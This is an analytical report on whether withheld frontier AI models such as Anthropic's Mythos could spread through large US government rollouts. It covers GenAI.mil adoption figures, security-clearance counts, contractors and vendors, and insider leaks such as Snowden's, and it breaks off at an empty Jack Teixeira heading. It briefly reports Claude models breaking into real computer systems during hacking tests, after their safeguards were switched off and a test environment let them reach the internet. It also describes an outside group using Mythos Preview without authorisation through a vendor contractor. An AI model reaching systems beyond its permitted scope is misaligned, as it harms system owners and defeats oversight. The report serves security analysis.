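GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI tools, is the best evidence of how fast an agency-wide rollout can grow. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the site on 9 December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini. The launch notice from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), promised further models to "all civilians, contractors, and military personnel" and presented the platform as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan.

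Hegseth made clear that he expected staff to use the tool. A launch-day email, which Joint Base San Antonio published in part, told them it was already on their desktops, and a memorandum ordered them to log in and make it part of their work "immediately". Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the trade publication DefenseScoop, reports that the launch was so abrupt that a senior army official and colleagues suspected hackers were behind the pop-up announcing it.

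At the beginning of February 2026, less than two months after the launch, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had had 1.1 million unique users. The total passed 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.6 million in June, according to CDAO (2026). By the end of August it was 1.7 million, in a workforce of about 3 million. Nearly two-thirds of those users had first tried it within eight weeks of its launch. If an agency gave everyone a withheld model and adoption followed the same pattern, the agency would have little time to notice a problem before most of its users had arrived.

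These totals count everyone who has ever used the platform, but some reports have confused them with the number of daily users. The mistake seems to have begun with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said in a June speech that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) then reported 1.5 million daily users. Later that month, the department counted just over 1.6 million people who had ever used GenAI.mil. For both figures to be right, more than nine in ten of those people would have had to use it every day.

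James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave a better estimate on 22 September. He said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). On those figures, daily users would be about 30% of everyone who had used the platform and a sixth of the workforce.

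Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the platform's entire history. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since the Pentagon had already given 1.7 million at the end of August, or the two officials may have been counting different things. Either way, around two million people have tried GenAI.mil, and probably far fewer rely on it daily.

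The larger number matters more for the risk of stolen logins, because an account that its owner has forgotten may still work. Daily use matters more for harm that takes many requests, because one person's heavy use stands out less among half a million regular users. Another measure of activity is the number of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. By June the department's staff had set up hundreds of thousands of them. Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every thirty users, and that there was a waiting list.

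GenAI.mil offers government versions of models already on public sale, so it shows the scale of adoption but is not a case of a withheld model. Google's Gemini came first, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon approved all of them for sensitive but unclassified information. Michael described what staff were getting as "basic in the commercial world", and the examples in the speech were job descriptions and reports to Congress.

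The public cannot get a special military edition of a model, but whether that edition counts as a withheld model depends on how it differs from the public one. OpenAI's edition keeps its data inside the government's environment and, according to OpenAI, has safeguards in both the model and the platform. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 was about permitted uses. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. A contract that permits more uses does not by itself make a model more capable. An edition without the filters that stop a public model from writing attack code would give its users a capability the public lacks, but nothing published about GenAI.mil suggests that it has such an edition.

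### What it would take to add a withheld model

Nearly two million people are already on the platform, so the Pentagon could in principle give them a withheld model by adding it to the menu. So far, though, it has been slow to add models. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced the ChatGPT deal about two months after the platform launched, but staff did not get ChatGPT until the end of August, more than six months after the announcement. That wait was far longer than the 30 days in Hegseth's strategy, even though people could already use ChatGPT at home.

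Computing power is another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department did not have the capacity to put AI into everything and needed to match the size of each model to the job. That is a reason not to give everyone the largest and most expensive model, even if it is safe, when most of them want help with routine documents. The limit may loosen, as the Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to build AI supercomputers and modernise its computing infrastructure.

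The more important change may be the move to classified networks. Mazol said the department would "proliferate" frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information to a named group even among people with clearances. Fewer people use these networks, and those who do have passed stricter checks. But Michael said that secret and top secret work must run in a specialised cloud isolated from other systems. A model there needs its own copy of the weights, so the move would increase the number of places that hold them even as the number of users fell. Mazol did not say whether the plan included models that the public cannot buy.

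### Mythos enters the government

Mythos came to Washington during a dispute between its developer, Anthropic, and the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon had moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk", and Trump had told all federal agencies to remove the company's tools within six months. So for much of 2026, agencies had orders to adopt the best AI quickly and also to stop using tools from the company that made the best-known withheld model.

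In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, sent an email about "potentially releasing a modified version" of Mythos to agencies. He wrote that officials were working with developers and the intelligence agencies to put safeguards in place first, and that more news should come within weeks. Bloomberg then reported that the White House was working to give agencies access. The next day, a spokesperson for OMB, where Barbaccia works, denied that the office was giving agencies access or had any policy process on the subject, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*.

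The two statements are compatible, because the only promise in the email was to keep people informed. Still, the email shows that officials were considering something more like a rollout and expected to alter the model first. If altering it meant adding safeguards, the result might have been closer to a public product than to the version Anthropic was withholding.

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview even though it is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Anthropic had given the model to around 40 organisations and named only 12. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos, but other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems. One of the two sources also said that the model was in wider use within the department. This is the closest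 thing in the public record to a sign of a broad military rollout, but it comes from one anonymous person and includes no numbers.

At civilian federal agencies, by contrast, many chief information officers (CIOs) still had neither the model nor instructions a month after Anthropic briefed them in early May. Five anonymous people described the situation in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. One said that CIOs were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used such models, and described a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. The complaints were about the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy.

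One of the five was less critical, saying that the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases and that some CIOs were keener than others. The same person pointed out that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", because an agency still has to check each flaw the model finds and decide what to do about it. An agency with too few engineers to fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from finding more, which is a practical reason for giving the model to a small team.

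These complaints appeared within days of NSPM-11. The White House was telling national security agencies to get the best models to their people without delay while, according to these sources, preventing civilian agencies from getting one. The two positions don't legally conflict, since most civilian departments don't work mainly on national security. But the case is a problem for the view that orders to adopt AI will spread a withheld model to every agency, because the White House issued the orders and was reportedly also slowing the model's spread.

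The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks, had been left out in April. On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were considering having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks. A few days later, Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported that CISA had received it about a week earlier. The White House had not yet set clear rules for its use. By July, CISA was scanning government code repositories for flaws, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), though the amount of code was unconfirmed.

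If one agency scans code for the others, the whole government can benefit from a withheld model without a rollout, because only a small team needs accounts. This would not suit every use, since an analyst who wants help with intelligence reports needs an account. But finding flaws in software is the main reason Anthropic gave for offering Mythos to anyone, and a department could have that done without giving its staff the model.

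### Tests on classified systems and the loss of access

Most of what is publicly known about the most sensitive use of Mythos comes from a senator's remark. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had got into nearly all of the country's classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. *The Economist* repeated it, but its defence editor later wrote that a US official thought Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses.

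*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, reports that a US official confirmed the finding on 23 June. The NSA declined to comment. The official's confirmation makes it safe to conclude that testers used Mythos on classified systems and that it found weaknesses. How many systems it got into, and how quickly, is still disputed. Red teams are small groups of specialists, so this is evidence that a withheld model reached very sensitive systems, but not that many people used it.

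By then the Commerce Department had sent its directive of 12 June, and Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos. One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who had corrected Warner said the red teams had lost access too, because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. The programme had about 150 members in more than 15 countries by then. CISA had access to the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name.

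The loss of access also gives a rough idea of how far Mythos had spread within the NSA. It had reached analysts as well as red teams, but the reports consistently describe its use in "parts" of the agency. If the whole agency had been using the model, outsiders would probably have heard complaints about stalled work in many offices when it was suddenly removed.

Access began to return two weeks after the directive. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) described an approval for "trusted" American organisations, and Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, reported that these included government agencies. Commerce withdrew the rest of the directive on 30 June, which also removed the legal obstacle for the NSA. It is not publicly known whether all NSA analysts got their accounts back.

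### From August to December 2026

Demand from the intelligence agencies continued. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA was then taking a leading role in the voluntary testing programme that the June executive order had set up, so Kosiba may have meant access for evaluation as much as for daily work. Late that month a judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

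In September, Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) quoted David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, as saying the agency was "looking at how to use an AI" to sort through more of what it collects. This is weak evidence about Mythos, which Imbordino did not mention. But if the NSA had already given all its analysts a frontier model for this kind of work, he probably would not have described it as still under study.

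Mythos 5.2 became available in AWS GovCloud on 30 November. Anthropic says it is the first Mythos model offered there, and that GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use one for work subject to ITAR, the American export rules for military technology. This opens the model to much more defence work, but not to whole departments, because access is still limited to verified security teams doing cyber defence. Anthropic treats its ordinary products differently, as the title of its *Claude for Government is now generally available* shows.

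### Whether any agency has rolled out a withheld model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an American agency giving a withheld model to most of its staff. The known users are parts of the NSA, CISA, red teams working on classified systems, and security teams that pass Anthropic's checks.

This absence is fairly good evidence for civilian departments, whose technology officials told reporters they did not have Mythos and would have had little reason to hide a rollout. It is weaker evidence for the intelligence agencies, which do not publish lists of their software, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex that may contain undisclosed instructions. Still, the NSA's use of Mythos and its loss of the newer version both became public within weeks, and a rollout to tens of thousands of people would have been harder to keep quiet. The public record also mostly concerns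 one company's model, and other developers may have supplied restricted models with less publicity.

The first half of the premise about numbers is therefore unproven. Orders to adopt AI have produced a very large user base for public models within months, but access to Mythos came through separate decisions about particular teams. For a withheld model to reach a workforce like GenAI.mil's, its developer would have to agree or the government would have to own it. The agency would also need enough computing power, and a senior official would have to decide to give ordinary staff a tool withheld from the public.

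Such a rollout may also be slower than a public release. Anthropic put the filtered Fable 5 on sale less than three months after it first withheld Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon took more than twice as long to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. If both delays are typical, the public will often have a version of a withheld model before a large agency can finish giving it to all its staff. The version with its cyber safeguards lifted is an exception, because Anthropic has restricted that kind of access since April, and the Pentagon could have added it in eight months.

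## Cleared staff, contractors and vendors who would have access

No American agency appears to have given a withheld model to most of its staff. Under the premise about numbers, an agency that did so would have a very large number of users, many of them contractors. The count of Americans with security clearances is in the millions, but it is old and doesn't measure how many people would use a model. It also leaves out many employees of the companies that build, host and test models. In April 2026, an outsider got into Claude Mythos with the help of one such person.

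### How many people hold clearances

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system, counted 4,917,751 people eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2012. The government had only estimates before ODNI began its counts. One from 2009 put the total at 2.4 million, about half the true number, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* recorded a rise of 232,628, to a peak of about 5.15 million.

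By 2015 the number of people with clearances had fallen to 4,249,053, of whom 1.36 million were cleared to Top Secret. The Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* attributes the decline largely to the Snowden leaks and a mass shooting by a cleared contractor at the Washington Navy Yard, both in 2013. But ODNI attributed most of the 2015 decline to the Pentagon cleaning up its records, as FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* noted. The number of people with access to secrets therefore probably fell by less than the totals did.

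The total reached a low of around 4.03 million in 2017. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) put it at 4,243,937 on 1 October 2019, which appears to be the latest public count for the whole government. The report separates people who were only eligible from those "in access", whom an agency had also briefed into classified information.

| Employer, 1 October 2019 | Eligible | In access | In access at Top Secret |
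|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including the military | 2,897,172 | 1,695,749 | 605,579 |
| Contractors | 1,030,280 | 944,974 | 472,576 |
| Other | 316,485 | 309,033 | 173,803 |
| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 1,251,958 |

Contractors made up about a quarter of the eligible people but 32% of those in access, and 38% of those in access at the Top Secret level. This is because 92% of eligible contractors were in access, compared with 59% of eligible government staff. The armed forces keep many people eligible in case they need access later. The true share of contractors was probably higher, because the "other" category consists mostly of people from a database that doesn't record their employer.

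### Why the present number is uncertain

ODNI left the split between government staff and contractors out of its report for 2016. It told the Federation of American Scientists that such information "might be of value to our adversaries", although the figures for earlier years were already public. It also blacked out the split for 2019 and released it only after an appeal, according to a later update to *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021). In August 2022, the 2019 report was still the latest ODNI had released, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), a recruitment site for cleared workers.

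Newer figures exist, but each covers a different group. In December 2024 the head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, told reporters that "roughly four million clearance holders" were enrolled in continuous vetting (Defense One, 2025). Continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of criminal and other records, has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years.

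The newest official figures, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, run through June 2026. They cover only the Pentagon and show increases in both the number of people eligible for access and the number in access. By ClearanceJobs' reading of an earlier edition, about 5.5 million people were eligible around the end of 2025, and more than 3 million of them were not in access. The number in access had stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million for several years.

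One department thus seems to have more cleared people than the entire government had in 2019. This is more likely because the two series count different groups than because of a surge in hiring. The Pentagon's total includes people who have left but remain eligible, and it omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies. People who have left the army will not be using an army AI platform, so 5.5 million is a poor estimate of potential users, and the number of people in access is a much better one.

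Even that figure depends on records that auditors distrust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared ODNI's statistics with the records of seven agencies that together report on more than 90% of cleared people. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (December 2025) found that 14 of the 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete. Nine of the inaccurate ones were off by at least half. Five of the agencies had entered different numbers in two boxes meant for the same figure.

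GAO checked each statistic separately and gave the smallest agency as much attention as the largest, so these errors don't show that the national total is wrong by half. But even the government can't establish the current total to the nearest hundred thousand.

### Eligibility, accounts, need-to-know and use

The number of people eligible for a clearance is the first of four numbers that discussions of leaks often treat as one. A clearance alone does not give anyone access to classified material, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains.

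The second is the number of people with an account on the network where the model runs. This can be smaller than the number of people in access, because some people need a clearance only because of where they work. Federal security rules also cover contracts whose workers don't need to know any secrets but might see or overhear them. For example, an electrician in a secure building may have a clearance but no account.

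The number of people with access can also exceed the number with clearances. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has had about two million users, who don't need clearances for their work on it because it handles only unclassified information. If an agency put a withheld model on its ordinary network, clearance statistics would not show the maximum number of users.

The third number is how many people have a need-to-know. That test excludes few people from a general-purpose tool, because nearly everyone who writes or programs could make some use of one. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended access to frontier models for every employee whose work could benefit from them. That standard is far looser, and an agency that followed it would in effect stop applying need-to-know to models.

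The fourth group is the people who use the tool. The Pentagon's September figures implied that somewhat more than half of its workforce of three million had tried GenAI.mil and that about a sixth used it nearly every day.

Suppose the government offered a withheld model to everyone in access at Top Secret, about 1.25 million people in 2019. At the rates of use seen on GenAI.mil, around 700,000 would try it and around 200,000 would use it on most days. If contractors tried it at the same rate as everyone else, they would make up at least 260,000 of the people who tried it. This is a rough illustration, not a forecast, because the counts are seven years old and people on secret networks may have either more or less use for a chatbot.

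The prediction about numbers therefore holds for a rollout across the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies as a whole, even with strict clearance rules. It fails for an agency that applies need-to-know to the model and gives it only to teams that look for software flaws. It may also fail at a small agency, where most of the staff could be only a few thousand people.

### The companies around a government model

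None of these counts is meant to include everyone who works on the system that delivers the model. At least five kinds of company may be involved. The developer trains the model. A cloud host runs the servers, as Amazon does for Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud. An integrator connects the model to the agency's data and software. Subcontractors supply people or products to any of the others. Outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before anyone else gets the model.

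Contracts differ, but with hosted access the usual division is roughly as follows.

| Company | Weights | Logs of use | Credentials | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds the original | Holds them if it runs the service | Issues them if it runs the service | Can read what it logs |
| Cloud host | Stores a copy | Stores them, though encryption may limit who can read them | Often runs the system that checks them | Carries them on its machines |
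| Integrator | Not normally | Has those of its own software | Holds the keys its software uses | Sees those its software handles |
| Subcontractor | Only if it helps to run the servers | Depends on the task | Often has a login to another company's systems | Depends on the task |
| Outside tester | Not normally | Keeps records of its tests | Has test accounts, sometimes without safeguards | Keeps them |

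The integrator's software identifies itself to the model with a key, a long password that belongs to the software rather than to any person. One key may serve ten thousand employees. Unless the integrator tells the developer who sent each request, the developer's logs show all the requests as coming from one customer, and a thief who copies the key can hide among them.

Outside testers are few, but they may work with the most dangerous version of a model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a set-up mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts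 and identified four such evaluations. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four. No outsider gained the use of a model this way, but Anthropic had trusted another company to keep a model without these safeguards off the internet, and that company's test environment failed to do so.

Suppliers of ordinary office software are also part of the chain. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an October 2026 announcement by researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights. This is mild evidence in the company's favour, because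 it suggests that a break-in through office software does not give direct access to the model.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In the clearest case of outsiders using a withheld model, a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord started using Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day it was announced in April 2026. The group belongs to a community that looks for unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported this, and the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

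To get in, the group needed access and the model's location. One member had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The others guessed the location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), hackers had earlier taken the information about those practices from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI systems. A security failure at one supplier therefore helped the group exploit its access through another.

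Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Nobody has publicly identified the vendor. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously since the launch and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

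The group had ordinary hosted use of a model that the public could not get. There is no report that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out, and the headlines that called this a leak were only partly right. The worst part of the episode is how long this use continued. Anthropic's statement referred to a report, which suggests that the company learned of the intrusion from journalists and not from its own monitoring, though it may have known more than it said.

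David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the intrusion "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies, and Lindner reckoned that thousands of people in them probably had access. But the intrusion is a poor example of the risk of giving many people access, because the known route ran through one of Anthropic's contractors, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an employee of the 40 companies was involved. The same contractor might have provided a way in even if Anthropic had not offered Mythos to anyone.

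Lindner also argued that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. The ease of the intrusion is a reasonable worry, but Lindner offered no evidence that China had gained access.

The case shows that a withheld model can reach outsiders on its first day through a single careless or disloyal person at a supplier. But keeping the number of official users small would not have prevented this, so an agency can't be confident that refusing a rollout is enough to contain a model.

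### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. These systems held unclassified data whose loss could severely damage military operations.

Pentagon rules did not let foreign engineers handle such data themselves, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. The engineer described the job and supplied the commands, and the escort typed or pasted them into the government's system. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell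 if they did.

Microsoft replied that its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that it had told the government about the escorts during the approval process. Several former officials said they had never heard of the arrangement. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using teams in China for this work. In August, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and a separate Pentagon investigation. ProPublica described a risk but did not report that anyone had stolen data this way.

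Officially, the person at the keyboard was always an American with a clearance, but the person who decided what to type was neither American nor cleared, and would not have appeared in a count of cleared people or of the system's users. If such a server held a model's weights, an escort would be a good deal of protection if they could tell a routine repair from an instruction to copy a file, and little if they could not. The fault therefore lay less in escorting itself than in whom Microsoft hired to do it.

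### What the industrial security rule requires

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the government's rules for contractors who handle classified information. A company must first obtain a clearance separate from those of its staff. An employee may see classified information only after being found eligible, signing a nondisclosure agreement and being judged to have a need to know. Subcontractors' employees count as cleared employees too.

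The company must also appoint officials for security and for insider threats, and report any compromise of classified information and any damaging information about its cleared staff. According to *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, it must train newly cleared employees to recognise insider threats before giving them access, and retrain all cleared employees every year.

Enforcement is thin for a system of this size. GAO (2026) found that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA used a little over 470 staff to carry out more than 4,600 security reviews of cleared contractors. DCSA documented 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. Some of the violations may have been trivial, and a stricter inspector would find more, so the count is a weak measure of how safe contractors are.

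More people may be coming to depend on one company's security. DCSA's industrial programme now lets small contractors and universities do secret and top secret work on a service provider's systems, without building secure facilities of their own, according to a March meeting report from NISPPAC (2026), the programme's advisory committee. A specialist provider may well protect its systems better than a small university could, but a dishonest administrator at the provider could reach the work of many customers.

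The rule's greatest weakness for withheld models is its scope. It defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of *classified* information, and a compromise as the unauthorised disclosure of that information. Unless the government classifies a commercial model or runs it on a classified system, an engineer who copies its weights has not compromised anything under the rule. The rule's definition of controlled unclassified information, the category below classified information, doesn't help much either. It excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or exist on an agency's behalf, which seems to describe a developer's weights exactly.

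Neither case would have broken the rule's central requirements, because Mythos Preview was a commercial product in a commercial vendor's environment and the Pentagon data on Microsoft's cloud was unclassified. An agency that wants contractors to guard a withheld model as they guard classified information has to write that duty into its contracts or move the model to a classified network where the rule applies to the whole system.

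### Who can switch the model off

Vendors can also pose a risk by withdrawing a model, and the national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, focuses more on this than on leaks. It requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* linked the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and called it the memorandum's most striking provision, because a company could not pull a model from military use even over safety concerns.

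The sentence is loosely drafted. The words about knowledge and approval might apply only to modifying a system, which would make the ban on being able to disable one absolute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies them to the whole ban, so a company may disable a system with prior approval. That reading is more sensible because every system needs maintenance.

The word "capability" matters more, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, whatever it has promised. Agencies may comply through "contractual clauses or other means". The mildest option is a contract that forbids a shutdown without consent, under which the developer could still turn the model off but would be liable for doing so. An agency could instead buy from several vendors, so that it depends on none of them. The memorandum favours this anyway, as it blames earlier administrations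 for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Or the agency could have the weights installed on machines that the government controls.

Only the last of these removes the capability. Moving the model from the developer to a cloud host would not satisfy someone who reads the clause strictly, because the host is also a company and can also cut the power. Agencies that take the clause literally therefore have a reason to hold copies themselves, although it never mentions weights.

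Agencies have good reasons to want this. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will keep working, and the company's managers are outside the chain of command. But in the best-known case of government users losing access to a withheld model, parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a Commerce Department order. The clause would not have prevented that, because it restrains companies and adversaries, not other parts of the government.

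It may also make misuse harder to stop. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak and wants to add a filter that refuses more requests. The filter could degrade the system for the agency's users and might well be a material modification, so the developer would need permission first. Closing one suspicious account is less likely to fall under the clause, since the system would keep working for everyone else. A careful contract could approve such steps in advance.

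NSPM-11 orders an end to contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts on which the firm is only a subcontractor. An integrator therefore could not keep such a developer's model in its product by acting as the prime contractor. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, for instance for testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

An agency running its own copy of a model would no longer rely on some of the people now involved in providing access to it. For example, it would not need to connect to the environment serving Anthropic where the contractor who helped the Discord group worked. But agencies also hire contractors to administer their systems, as the NSA did with Edward Snowden, and those administrators could reach the weights. The developer would still have its original copy and its suppliers, so the government's copy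 would be an additional one to protect. If an outsider got into the government's copy, the developer would have no logs showing the intrusion and no way to shut the intruder out.

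## What the Snowden and Teixeira leaks show about large user bases

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances and took documents that their jobs did not require them to read. The officials who reviewed the two cases wrote mostly about privileges that went beyond a person's duties and warnings that nobody passed on. They said little about how many people had access. Anyone who argues that a user base of a million people will leak is likely to cite these cases, but a small organisation can have the same problems.

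### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents about the NSA's surveillance. Their source was Snowden, a 29-year-old employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton who had already left for Hong Kong. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which took the committee's staff two years and is hostile to Snowden. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the staff did not interview him or his colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The summary states without qualification that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, while a footnote mentions a claim that official records show he did. The review's account of the NSA's security is more trustworthy, because it draws on the agency's own forensic work and embarrasses the government,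 which supplied the information.

Snowden left the CIA in 2009 and became a systems administrator on NSA contracts for a firm that Dell bought the same year. Systems administrators install software, move files and keep computers running, so they need wider access than the people who read the files. In 2012 Snowden moved to an NSA site in Hawaii. He began copying documents in bulk that July, a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him over an email argument. He continued into the following spring.

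According to the committee, none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He used software that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators' ordinary work and used his privileges to search colleagues' personal drives. Several colleagues gave him their login details, and one of them later lost a clearance and resigned.

The government missed several chances to stop Snowden. The CIA had entered information about him in the database that agencies use to check clearances, though it is redacted in the public version of the review. The NSA did not see the entry because it had checked the database shortly before. In 2010 the CIA refused Snowden access to its information because of the entry, but in 2012 he was working as an administrator on the NSA's networks. In between, an outside firm carried out a routine reinvestigation without speaking to his CIA supervisors. It obtained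 character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was much fuller than most people's and asked why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted the job. The copying did not trigger the NSA's automatic alerts, because moving large amounts of data between servers was part of his work. Administrators are generally hard to monitor because their legitimate activity can look much like theft.

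Nobody outside the government can check how much Snowden took. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), the press release for the public version, calls 1.5 million documents an estimate. The review gives both "more than 1.5 million" and "nearly 1.5 million", and excludes 374,000 blank documents. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that the official totals were too high because investigators could not separate the files he copied from those he had only touched. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the official total, or fewer than 1,500 documents. The number that reached a foreign government is probably the most important, but it is unknown.

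In the committee's view, fairly simple controls would have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it. These controls, which would not have reduced the number of people with accounts, included software to detect bulk downloading, a second person to approve transfers to removable media, and workstations that did not accept such media unless the user's job required it.

### How far the NSA repaired its controls

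After the leak, the NSA started a programme called Secure the Net, with 40 measures against insider threats. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven measures that dealt with privileged access, and reported in August 2016. The NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively and two partly. It had failed on the other three: monitoring what privileged users did, reducing their number, and reducing the number of people authorised to move data on removable media.

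At the time of the Snowden leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which officials could no longer produce for the auditors. A similar list of people who could move data had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so the agency made everyone who wanted that permission reapply. It then compared the number of applications with an earlier, unsupported estimate and reported the difference as a reduction. Over the next year, the number of people allowed to move data and the number of privileged users both rose steadily.

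The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. An unlocked rack is one weakness among many in a building full of documents, but it is more serious in a building that hosts a withheld model because the rack might contain the weights.

The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that it had acted in a hurry, on a very large network, while its mission kept changing. It also said that no agency can eliminate the risk from insiders, and the auditors agreed. The auditors had picked measures they considered high-risk, so the NSA's record on all 40 may have been better. Even so, the NSA had strong reason to reduce the number of people with Snowden's kind of access, and three years later it had more of them than when it started counting. An agency planning a rollout should not assume that it can give out privileges freely and take them back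 later.

### Jack Teixeira

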